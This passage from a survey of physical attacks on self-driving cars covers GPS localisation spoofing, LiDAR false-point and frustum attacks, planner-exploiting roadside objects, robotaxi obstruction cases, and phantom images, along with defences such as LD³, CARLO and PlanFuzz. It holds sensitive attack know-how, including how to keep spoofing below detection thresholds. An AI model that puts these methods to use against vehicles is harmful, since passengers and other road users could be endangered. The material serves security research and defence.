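A camera that sees the lane lines can reveal the error, because the car appears off-centre in the image while the filter places it in the middle. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a defence on this comparison, called LD³. It converts both measurements into a distance from the lane centre and keeps a running sum of their disagreement:

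$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b)$$

Here r_i is the difference between the two distances at check i, and b is an allowance for ordinary errors. LD³ raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The researchers set b to 0.6 metres and τ to 0.1. A lasting difference of 0.5 metres never triggers an alarm, one of 0.65 metres triggers it at the third check, and anything above 0.7 metres triggers it immediately.

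LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on four KAIST recordings before the car touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. An older approach, which predicts the car's movement from its steering and speed commands, did little better than guessing. Its motion model was wrong by more than a metre within one second on a winding route.

The perfect score is partly due to how the test was done. The researchers chose the values of b and τ that worked best on the same recordings used in the test. They also appear to have made the attacks easier to detect. Since the recorded car never swerved, they shifted the filter's position one way and the camera's measurement the other way by the same distance. This makes the disagreement twice the localisation error, whereas in a real car the two would be equal.

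LD³ also did well in closed-loop simulation, which does not have this problem. It detected every attack in ten runs of each of four scenarios, and the car always stopped in its lane. The average maximum deviation was between 0.43 and 0.69 metres. Without the defence, the car fell off the road or hit a tree, barrier or lane divider.

### Stopping without a trusted position

After an alarm, LD³ stops the car in its lane. It steers by combining the car's position estimate with the camera's lane detection, because the lane detection could also have been attacked, for example with a road patch like those of Sato and colleagues. It gives less weight to whichever measurement has recently shown larger deviations from the lane centre. When the car braked but kept steering by the attacked position, more than 75% of attacks on one highway recording still succeeded. With the combined measurement, the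 car crossed a lane line in four highway cases but always stopped inside its lane.

Shen and colleagues also tested the defence's response on a vehicle-sized chassis in a car park, at 4.5 and 9 mph. The chassis stopped within about 10 centimetres of the lane centre on average, whereas without the defence it drifted more than 2 metres before an operator stopped it. The researchers added the false deviation directly to the position estimate and took the lane lines from the map, so the test covered real braking and steering but not GPS spoofing or lane detection.

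An attacker who knows the settings could keep the disagreement just below 0.7 metres, which is enough for the car to touch the line in a 3.5-metre lane. In the 2.7-metre local lane that Shen's group used for its original goals, the car would be about 40 centimetres over the line. If the attacker could also predict large lane-detection errors, the undetected deviation would reach 1.06 to 1.14 metres on the two local recordings. This counts as a failed attack in the 2023 paper because its lanes are wider and its off-road goal is 1.3 metres, but the deviation exceeds the earlier goal of 0.895 metres.

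LD³ switches off where there are no lane markings, as at many junctions. Shen and colleagues consider this a small gap because FusionRipper's attacker cannot choose where a weak period occurs. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts (0.8%) reached their goal on an unmarked stretch. The work of Zhang's group weakens this argument, because cars often turn or accelerate from a standstill at junctions, and an attacker who exploits those movements might succeed there much more often than 0.8% of the time.

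The researchers also left out simultaneous attacks on localisation and lane detection, which they consider very hard to coordinate. Forcing the car to stop is much easier, because an attacker only has to set off the alarm, with either false GPS signals or a patch on the road. The safe halt and hard braking proposed against camera attacks have the same weakness.

### Authenticated signals and newer detectors

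Cryptographic authentication would let a receiver reject fabricated satellite signals, although an attacker might still record genuine ones and replay them. Europe's Galileo system already offers such authentication. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most autonomous vehicles on the road have older receivers that cannot use it.

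Aldeen and colleagues trained an image-and-text model to describe what the car is doing, such as turning right or standing still, and compare this with the movement that GPS implies. On drives in Alabama with simulated spoofing, it reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, of 94% to 95%. They place gradual drift in the car's estimated position largely outside the method's scope. Under an attack like FusionRipper, the camera and GPS can both indicate that the car is driving straight ahead while it moves towards the edge of the road.

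*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) addresses gradual attacks, which traditional methods struggle to detect. Its example splits a 10-metre false shift into ten steps of 1 metre. On a narrow local road, a single 1-metre error in the fused position would be enough for an off-road attack.

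## False LiDAR returns that make a car brake

False light pulses aimed at a car's LiDAR can make it detect an obstacle on a clear road, and a car that detects one a few metres ahead should brake. FusionRipper's false GPS signals gave a car the wrong position but didn't affect how it detected the road. Three studies between 2019 and 2021 studied the LiDAR attack. The earliest required full knowledge of the target's detection software, and the later two required none. None of them tried the attack on a moving self-driving car. The laser equipment may now limit attackers more than their knowledge of the software does.

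### How a timed pulse becomes a false point

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times the echo. Light travels at a known speed, c, so an echo that arrives after time t comes from an object at distance

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A LiDAR pulse takes about 33 nanoseconds to reach a surface 5 metres away and return, and each additional nanosecond means the surface is 15 centimetres farther away. The sensor times echoes from many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the car. If a suitable pulse from another laser reaches the sensor while it is timing an echo, the sensor records a point where there is no surface.

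Suppose an attacker 10 metres away answers each LiDAR pulse immediately. The LiDAR receives the answer 67 nanoseconds after firing and records a point 10 metres away, at the attacker's position. A later answer puts the point further away. To put it nearer, the attacker must send a pulse before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, which requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire. Older sensors fire in a fixed sequence, which makes this prediction possible.

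*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) built on earlier experiments that had created false LiDAR points. In indoor tests on a 16-laser Velodyne sensor, the researchers produced about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, in a strip 8° wide.

### White-box access to Apollo's perception

Creating false LiDAR points is easier than making a car's software detect an obstacle. Cao and colleagues used software to add false points to a LiDAR recording of a street in Sunnyvale, then ran Baidu Apollo's perception on the result. They replayed the patterns from the laboratory, tried them at 100 angles around the car, and then tested 100 random patterns of 160 points each. Apollo did not report an obstacle in any of these tests.

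They then assumed white-box access to Apollo's detection network and the steps around it. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid seen from above, and the network estimates for each cell whether it belongs to an obstacle. The attack loss combines two of the network's outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - p_i\,o_i)\,g_i$$

Here o_i is the probability that cell i belongs to an obstacle, p_i is the confidence of the detection, and g_i is a weight that peaks where the attacker wants the obstacle. A cell adds 0.19 g_i to the loss when o_i and p_i are both 0.9, and 0.99 g_i when both are 0.1. A low loss therefore means a confident detection of an obstacle where the attacker wants one.

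An attacker spoofing LiDAR has much less freedom than one using a printed patch, where every pixel can change. Cao and colleagues allowed only changes their laser could plausibly produce: rotating a recorded pattern around the sensor, moving it nearer or further away, and stretching its height. Ordinary gradient-based optimisation often got stuck, but starting it from many different positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%.

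The better-known success rate of about 75% applies only to patterns of 60 points. The average of 43.3% also includes patterns of 20 and 40 points, which represent attackers with weaker equipment. An attack counted as successful if Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in a single frame. All 300 test frames came from the same 30-second drive. Patterns of 60 points that worked in one frame still worked more than 75% of the time, on average, over the next 1.5 seconds.

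The road surface contributed to these successes. In one case, an attack with 20 false points led Apollo to detect an obstacle of 283 points, most of them real reflections from the ground. Apollo had merged the road with the false points above it because the grid discards much of the height information. Cao and colleagues suggest filtering out ground reflections before detection.

### An emergency brake and a blocked car

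Cao and colleagues fed sequences of successful frames to Apollo 3.0 in its own simulation tool, Sim-control. A false obstacle close ahead made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. In another test, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green. Apollo can drive around a stationary object, but by default it needs at least 15 metres to do so, and the false obstacle was much closer.

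Sim-control has no vehicle physics, so the simulated car follows the planner's output exactly. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually provide on a dry road. At a more realistic 8 metres per second squared, the car would take 1.5 seconds and about 9 metres to stop. The simulation shows that Apollo's planner commands maximum braking, but not how a real car would move. It also doesn't measure how often the attack causes braking, because the researchers used only frames that had already fooled the detector.

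A hard brake lasts only a second or two and endangers the passengers and the traffic behind. To cause one, the attacker has to keep a laser on a small sensor on a moving car, but only briefly. A blocked car is much easier to aim at because it stands still, but the attacker has to maintain the false obstacle for as long as the car is meant to stay. Once the laser is off, the car would presumably drive on.

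### Why sparse points pass for a nearby car

Cao's group used white-box access to make patterns that worked on one network. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 such patterns for the newer Apollo 5.0 and tried them on two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, but none worked on either.

Sun and colleagues then asked why 60 points could pass for a car. A real car 5 to 8 metres away produces about 2,000 points and spans about 15° of the sensor's view. Real cars produce few points when they are far away or mostly hidden by another object. A detector has to recognise cars in both situations, and they suspected that it would accept the same few points in a place where a real car could not produce so few.

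To test this, they took the LiDAR points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a collection of real street recordings, and placed them 5 to 8 metres ahead with nothing in front of them. All three detectors still reported every car, almost always with less than a 10% change in confidence. The result was the same for 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. One usable pattern had only 38 points and was less than 5° wide.

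The likely reason is that these networks rely on local patterns. The points of a hidden car lie well apart from those of the object hiding it, so a network can learn to recognise the car from its few visible points without taking the other object into account. The networks also recognise a car in much the same way wherever it is. This is useful in normal driving, but it means that points typical of a distant car can be detected as a nearby car if they appear close to the sensor.

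The attack is black-box for the detection software. The attacker needs no queries and no surrogate model, because the pattern of false returns imitates part of a car and can be copied from a recording or generated from a 3D model. The attack is not black-box for the sensor, because the attacker must know the LiDAR well enough to predict its pulses.

Sun and colleagues improved the laser equipment to produce up to 200 points in a strip 10° wide, then tested patterns within those limits on almost 15,000 KITTI point clouds. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on each of the three detectors. Most of the patterns existed only in software, but they produced two with a real laser in the laboratory. When they inserted those recorded points into the KITTI data, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time.

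More accurate versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN were easier to fool. Retraining on point clouds with false cars lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN. It also made both detectors more than 10% worse at finding real cars that were hard to see, probably because those cars resemble the false ones.

### Checking whether a car blocks the light behind it

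A real car stops laser light, so the sensor should record very little from inside or behind it. Sun and colleagues' defence, CARLO, divides the box around a detected car into small cells and calculates how much of the box is empty:

$$f = \frac{\text{cells that laser light passed through}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

f is low for a real car, because its surface shields the space behind it, and high for a false car, because most pulses pass through the box and hit the road or a building beyond. Calculating f takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is too slow for heavy traffic. CARLO therefore first counts the points behind the box, which is quicker, and calculates f only for unclear cases. This cuts the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

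CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. The few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. SVF, a redesigned detector that also processes the point cloud as seen from the sensor, reduced the rate to 2.3%, but it needs retraining and was slightly less accurate in normal use. Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about each defence. These attackers failed, but they could only shift and rotate a pattern, so the result is weak evidence that the defences would stop more sophisticated attackers.

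CARLO removes the false obstacle and lets the car continue, which is an advantage over the safe halts proposed against camera and GPS attacks. But an attacker may be able to make it remove a real obstacle. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, placed false points behind real cars so that laser light seemed to have passed through them. With up to 200 points, the attack made CARLO reject more than 40% of real cars 50 metres away. CARLO also rejected very few false cars at 30 metres, where even a real car produces few points.

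### How a camera changes the attack

A camera offers another check, since it shows an empty road where the LiDAR detects a car. Hallyburton and colleagues repeated Sun's attack on four detectors that combine the two sensors. Against three of them, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, even without any special defence. The exception was EPNet, which was already unreliable. Nearly 40% of the objects it detected in recordings without an attack did not exist.

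This protection works only if the false car is somewhere no car appears in the camera image. A single camera shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere in a frustum, a pyramid of space that widens outward from the lens. Hallyburton and colleagues placed the false points inside a real car's frustum, either nearer or further away than the car. The image then confirms that there is a car in that direction, and the false points supply the wrong distance.

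In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 genuine LiDAR points. Twenty false points, scattered at random 7 metres behind it, made a fusion detector report the car there instead of at its real position. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is. The defence CARLO missed at least 92% of the successful attacks in a sample, and another defence, SVF, missed 90%.

The researchers tested more than 75 million combinations of vehicle, number of points and distance on seven detectors. For real cars 15 to 60 metres away, at least one combination worked almost every time on nearly all the detectors. These figures measure how many cars an attacker could exploit with the best settings, not how often a single attempt would succeed, since an attacker on the road could not try thousands of settings on the same frame.

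To make a car brake, the false points have to appear nearer than the real car ahead. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this on Apollo with the LGSVL simulator, which did not let them alter sensor data during a drive. Instead, they recorded a drive behind another car, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it and replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. The car braked hard and stopped in the middle of its lane. After that point, the recording no longer matched the car's movement, because the car in the recording had kept driving. The test is therefore better evidence that the car would start braking than that it would remain stopped.

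In the more limited physical experiments, the researchers used a laser behind a target car to move a cluster of false points nearer and further away in real LiDAR data. The target car moved in some trials, but the laser and the victim's sensor were always stationary.

### Two routes from a false object to the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and drew graphs of how errors spread through a car's software. They judge that false obstacles less than 5 metres away remain difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors, because an attacker's laser can produce only a limited number of points and covers a narrow angle, and because newer LiDARs have built-in protection.

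The geometry supports their first two claims. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 20° at 5 metres, twice the width of the strip Sun's group could fill. At 35 metres it spans 3° and produces far fewer points, so an attacker could imitate the whole visible surface.

In the alternative that Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe, the false car moves, because a distant car is normally no reason to brake. The tracking module links the false car's positions from frame to frame and estimates its speed and direction. The prediction module extends that movement into the next few seconds and may predict that the car will cut in. If it does, the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision, although the false car is still some distance away.

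The attack can still work if it fails in some frames, because tracking bridges short gaps in detection. But the false object has to move plausibly, since a tracker rejects large jumps, as Apollo's position filter does.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested part of this route. At a simulated intersection with a real car 35 metres away, they created ten clusters over two seconds that seemed to accelerate towards the victim. Their tracker accepted eight, and the resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second. The test did not include a planner. They had wanted to try such attacks on Apollo, but it could hardly take evasive action even when given perfect information about a simulated car driving straight at it. The attack may therefore fail at the planner, at least on Apollo.

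A false car that cuts in would also be harder to match to the camera image. The frustum attack requires the false points to stay in line with a real vehicle, as the cluster at the intersection did. A false car changing lanes would move sideways across the image, and unless a real car did the same, the LiDAR and camera data would conflict. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion, so there is little evidence about how often such a conflict would protect the car.

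The false moving car is also better suited to causing a hard brake than a lasting stop. Once it has passed, or the predicted collision fails to happen, the victim can drive on. To hold the victim in place, the false car would have to stop in front of it, which brings back the problem of imitating a nearby object. However, it might be able to stop more than 5 metres away. Apollo 3.0 would not drive around anything within 15 metres, and at 12 metres a car spans less than 9°, which is within the strip that Sun's group could fill. Cao and colleagues did not test obstacles at that distance.

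### Newer LiDARs and moving vehicles

Newer sensors vary when they fire, which makes the timing harder to predict, and some give their pulses a pattern, or fingerprint, that a genuine echo must match. Cao and colleagues suggested randomised firing in 2019. This protection works at any distance, so an attacker does not get around it by making the false car more distant, as they can with the narrow angle.

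*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes an attack on these newer sensors that fires rapid pulses without synchronising with them. It removes real objects from the point cloud, so a car under this attack would be more likely to hit something than to brake unnecessarily. The survey also describes PLA-LiDAR, which synchronises with the sensor and can inject thousands of points, compared with 200 in Sun's study. Its researchers tested it with both the attacker's and the victim's vehicles moving. Cao's and Hallyburton's groups had left open the problem of aiming under those conditions. The PLA-LiDAR researchers targeted object detection, which comes before the decision to brake.

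More recent experiments with real lasers have focused on localisation. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests on ground vehicles in which false returns shifted the position estimated by three common localisation methods by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where many distinctive surfaces had often protected the car. It also proposes a defence that compares the LiDAR position with movement estimated from inertial sensors. Both attacks show that laser spoofing is still practical outside the laboratory, but they are expected to cause a lane departure rather than a forced stop.

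Mirrors could bypass the sensor's timing protection. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors to redirect the LiDAR's own pulses, so that objects appear in the wrong place or disappear. The redirected pulses return as genuine echoes, so a fingerprint check would presumably accept them. The attacker needs no electronics or knowledge of the firing sequence. In the CARLA simulator, using models based on measurements, the mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and caused hazardous driving. These simulated results do not show how a moving car on a real road would respond.

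## Forced stops with no knowledge of the car: roadside objects, traffic cones and projected images

The laser and mirror attacks make a car's LiDAR detect things that are not there. A car can also stop for real objects that it detects correctly, even when they are not in its way. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) made two open-source driving systems stop permanently on clear simulated roads by putting cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the lane.

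The error in these cases is in behavioural planning, the part of a modular stack that decides whether to keep driving, stop or change lane. Wan and colleagues suspected that companies make this part as cautious as possible, because a single fatal crash can lead to lawsuits and even the sale of the business. An attacker can exploit that caution.

### When a stop is a flaw

Wan and colleagues call the result semantic denial of service. A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable to its users. In the semantic kind, the software keeps running, but the attacker makes the planner replace a normal driving decision with an overly cautious one, so the car never completes its journey or completes it much less well. The car may brake sharply, stop permanently or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

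A box in the middle of the lane would also stop a car, but rightly so. To tell a flaw from a justified stop, the researchers wrote rules called planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, sets conditions for the objects around the car and states what the planner must keep doing as long as those conditions hold. For a car following its lane, the invariant amounts to:

$$\big(\text{every } x \in O \text{ is irrelevant}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no stop}$$

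O is the set of objects around the car. A box or parked bicycle is irrelevant if it is completely outside the car's lane. A vehicle is irrelevant if it follows the car or keeps to another lane, and a pedestrian if they are off the road and not heading for the car's path. If every object in O is irrelevant and the planner stops anyway, the planner has a flaw.

The conditions come from ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, so they involve some judgement. A careful driver might well slow down for boxes on both sides of a narrow street, but stopping there permanently is much harder to justify.

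### Apollo's 40-centimetre margin

Before Baidu Apollo 5.0 drives on, it checks that its lane is wide enough. In the simplified version of the code that Wan and colleagues give, the planner starts with the lane's two edges. It then adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to any stationary object nearby and treats any strip of the lane within that margin as unusable. If the remaining width is less than the width of the car, 2.11 metres by default, it marks the lane as blocked.

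With objects just outside both edges of a lane of width L, this happens if

$$L - 2 \times 0.4 < 2.11, \quad \text{that is, if } L < 2.91 \text{ m}$$

In an empty 2.7-metre urban lane, the planner calculates that there is only 1.9 metres of room for a car 2.11 metres wide. The car actually has almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side, the same as without the boxes. On a single-lane road it has no other way past, so it stops permanently. In a 3.6-metre highway lane, the planner would calculate 2.8 metres of room, which is enough.

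Autoware, the other system in the study, has a margin of 1.2 metres, three times Apollo's. Wan and colleagues calculate that roadside objects could block Autoware on roads up to 4.35 metres wide, which includes ordinary highway lanes as well as narrow streets.

The margin keeps the car from hitting things, so developers can't just remove it. Wan and colleagues suggest making it smaller at low speeds, when a car needs less room, so that the car could drive slowly between the boxes. They leave the design to later work, because the right margin also depends on the vehicle and road conditions.

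### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically and ran it on the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. It starts from a moment in a simulated drive, adds objects at random, moves any that break the invariant's conditions to the nearest permitted position, and then runs the planner.

PlanFuzz guides its search using values inside the planner's code as well as the planner's decision, because most arrangements of objects don't change the decision. Under the lane-width rule, for example, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 metres is closer to causing a stop than one that leaves 2.5 metres, even though the car drives on in both cases. The tool keeps the arrangements that come closest to causing a stop, varies them and tests the new versions. This guidance cut the average time to find Apollo's lane-width flaw from 1,278 seconds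 to 165. A general-purpose testing tool, without the guidance or the position rules, found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Both versions of Apollo had all seven of the Apollo flaws.

| Driving situation | Planner | What triggers the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A vehicle following behind | Lane change abandoned |
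| Passing an obstacle by using another lane | Apollo | A vehicle or object beyond the obstacle | Permanent stop |
| Passing an obstacle by using another lane | Apollo | A stationary object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
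| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Moving vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Wan and colleagues count seven flaws that can cause a permanent stop and one that causes only an emergency stop. The seven include the pedestrian leaving the junction, though this seems more likely to cause hard braking than a permanent stop because the pedestrian has to keep moving. The researchers attribute eight of the nine flaws to overly cautious rules or settings and the other to a probable programming error.

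The stop-sign flaw occurs at junctions where every incoming road has a stop sign. Apollo waits there for vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it. It used a distance threshold of 5 metres to decide whether a bicycle was in a lane, which is more than the full width of a highway lane. Apollo could therefore treat a bicycle parked off the road as waiting at the junction, and wait indefinitely for it to leave.

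During the search, the planners received the exact position and size of every object, so detection errors cannot explain the results. The researchers then tested three of the flaws with the complete driving systems in the LGSVL simulator. Autoware braked for boxes at the roadside and stopped about 10 metres before them. It was still there half an hour later, and its code would have kept it there indefinitely. Apollo waited at an empty junction for parked bicycles. In the lane-changing test, Apollo stayed in its lane and missed the best route.

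They also drove a Lincoln MKZ with LiDAR along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The test was open-loop, because a person was driving and Autoware's commands never reached the brakes. It still shows that real LiDAR data lead the planner to the same decision.

### Code for the developer, boxes for the attacker

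PlanFuzz requires white-box access to the planner. Its user has to supply the source code and mark the lines where the planner decides to stop. Marking them took one researcher less than an hour. Wan and colleagues designed the tool for developers, who have the code. The attacker they describe cannot tamper with the car's software or sensors and needs only ordinary objects.

Such an attacker must still know, or guess, that a particular arrangement works. Anyone can read the code of Apollo and Autoware, but for a commercial robotaxi, an attacker would have to watch where the cars get stuck. Wan and colleagues describe a passenger's video in which a Waymo car stood for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that were not blocking its way. They suspect the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but there is no official explanation. The nine flaws they found are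 all in open-source software. Those in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, the newest version at the time.

The study left out learned planners, which were then experimental. A network that outputs waypoints has no fixed margin in its code, but it could have learned similar caution from its training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that a search could use the network's gradient instead of the values in the code.

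### Traffic cones on robotaxis in San Francisco

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. Their group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed the expansion of the city's two services, Waymo and Cruise (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night, and they reached their third and last car about 70 minutes after setting out. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reported dozens of incidents over a few months.

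The activists needed a cone and a few seconds beside the car, but no knowledge of its software. Neither company answered when KQED, a local broadcaster, asked why a cone disables the cars. The cone may block a sensor, or the car may treat an object touching its bodywork as a sign of a collision, and stopping would be reasonable in either case. A human driver would probably stop too, but would then get out and remove the cone. The protest therefore worked more because nobody was in the car than because of any mistake in perception or planning, and it is not clear that a planning invariant should forbid such a stop.

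Accounts differ on how the stop ends. According to Urban@UW, the car stays stationary until someone removes the cone. Thubron, in *San Francisco protestors are disabling autonomous vehicles using traffic cones*, cites a local television report that technicians have to reset a disabled car. If so, removing the cone may not be enough to get the car moving again.

Thubron reports that Waymo called the practice vandalism and said it would call the police on anyone who interfered with its fleet, while Cruise pointed to its safety record. Neither company mentioned changing its cars at the time. In August, California's utilities regulator voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers around the clock. According to KQED, Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise up to 300 at night, so the protesters stopped only a small share of them.

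The cars also got stuck on their own, which makes deliberate stops harder to recognise from the outside unless the cone is still in place. San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023).

### Deliberate obstruction in 2025 and 2026

In more recent cases, people have mostly blocked the road. These are not forced stops in the strict sense, because a car should stop for a person standing in front of it. Wan and colleagues exclude obstacles directly ahead of the car from their definition for the same reason. The cases still matter for a threat model because blocking the road is the easiest way to stop a car, and because they show how a driverless service responds.

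In Santa Monica, beeping and flashing lights from two Waymo charging sites kept residents awake. By August 2025 some of them were blocking the cars with cones, their own vehicles and their bodies, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*. Waymo called the police six times. The Independent reports that nobody was arrested and that Waymo failed to get a temporary restraining order against one resident.

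A court order of 27 July 2026 barred Waymo from using the two sites between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). A state appeals court suspended the order while it considers Waymo's appeal, the Santa Monica Daily Press reports.

Crowds and individuals have also stopped cars in San Francisco. In September 2025, people surrounded and climbed on Waymos in the Marina District, and at one point three cars were stalled. Police had to clear the crowd, according to Frances Wang's *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb*. In January 2026, one man kept a Waymo with three passengers stopped for six minutes while he punched its windows and shouted at them. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* explains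 that the cars stop when they detect a person close by.

The most persistent case comes from Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026 and police link one man to about 30 incidents. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, citing the *New York Times*, says that according to the police report he parked in front of the Waymos, put cones around them and threw eggs. Waymo put its costs at about $2,000. The district attorney's office first said that no crime had occurred because there was no damage, but later began collecting evidence of possible damage.

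Laser and GPS attacks require equipment that attackers risk prosecution for using. The man in Denver needed only a car and some cones. He repeated the method for weeks, although Waymo's cameras recorded him, and had not been charged when these reports appeared.

### What operators changed and what remote staff can do

The clearest change in operation came in June 2025, when, according to Gazetteer SF, Waymo suspended service across large parts of downtown San Francisco and the Mission District during protests. Suspending service protects the cars and their passengers, but it also lets a crowd shut down the service in an area without touching a car.

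Waymo has also made its driving more assertive over the years, as SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) notes, though the cars remain very cautious around pedestrians. Making them less cautious would shorten some of the stops that attackers force, but it would increase the danger to everyone else on the street, because the car can't reliably tell whether the person at its bumper is an attacker, a child or a passer-by who has fallen.

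Remote staff are an alternative, but they can help with only some stops. If the planner has misjudged a clear lane, as in the PlanFuzz cases, a person looking at the camera images may be able to tell the car that it can go. Even that can fail, as it did in the Waymo video that Wan and colleagues describe. The car called for remote help twice, the help made matters worse, and a roadside team had to come.

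Remote staff cannot remove a real obstacle from the car's path. During the six-minute attack in January 2026, the passengers called Waymo's support line and learned that there was no override, and the company did not take control of the car, according to SFist. The car drove off by itself once the man had stepped far enough away, so he controlled how long the stop lasted, at least while he paid attention.

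A power cut in December 2025 left Waymos blocking streets across San Francisco, and the company paused its service, according to the Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reports that people had to move 64 vehicles by hand or by driving them, apparently after the same power cut. Those stops were unintended, but an attacker who could stop many cars at once would create the same need for staff on the spot.

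Since July 2026, a California law has required operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, points out that answering quickly does not by itself move a stuck car.

### Phantom images in front of a Tesla

A projected image can also stop a car by looking like a real object or person. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested brief images of this kind, which they call phantoms, on two commercial driver-assistance systems: the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of its onboard computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. Both systems treated a flat image shown for a fraction of a second as a real object.

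In the best-known test, a stop sign added to an advertisement on a digital billboard made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. Like Tencent's test with stickers on the road, this was a system-level success on a commercial car. The attacker needs control of a billboard or a projector, but no access to the car or its software and no surrogate model, because the phantom is an ordinary picture of a sign.

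Sources differ on how briefly the sign can appear and still fool a car. Nassi and colleagues state on their project page that the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for 125 milliseconds. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 420 milliseconds as the time that reliably fooled the Tesla, and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye. Both could be true if the shorter image sometimes worked on the Tesla. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 125 milliseconds and 5.8 metres in 420 milliseconds. A driver who glances away could miss the sign and not know why the car is braking.

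Another sensor would help detect some phantoms. A projected pedestrian has no body to reflect a LiDAR pulse, so LiDAR could expose it, just as a camera can expose a false LiDAR obstacle. A sign shown on a billboard is harder to reject with LiDAR because a real sign is also a flat panel at the roadside.

The Tesla's driver could have cut the stop short by pressing the accelerator, but only after the car had begun to brake. The tests are six years old and don't show how current Tesla or Mobileye systems respond to the same images.

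### Hiding a sign from four commercial cars

Commercial cars were much harder to fool with printed patches. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which.

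The patches were meant to hide a sign, so the direct danger is a car that fails to stop, the opposite of a forced stop. The researchers reproduced three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and prepared each on two surrogate models. They had no knowledge of the cars' own networks and could not query them. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With six patches for each pair, the team had 30 combinations and tested each three times.

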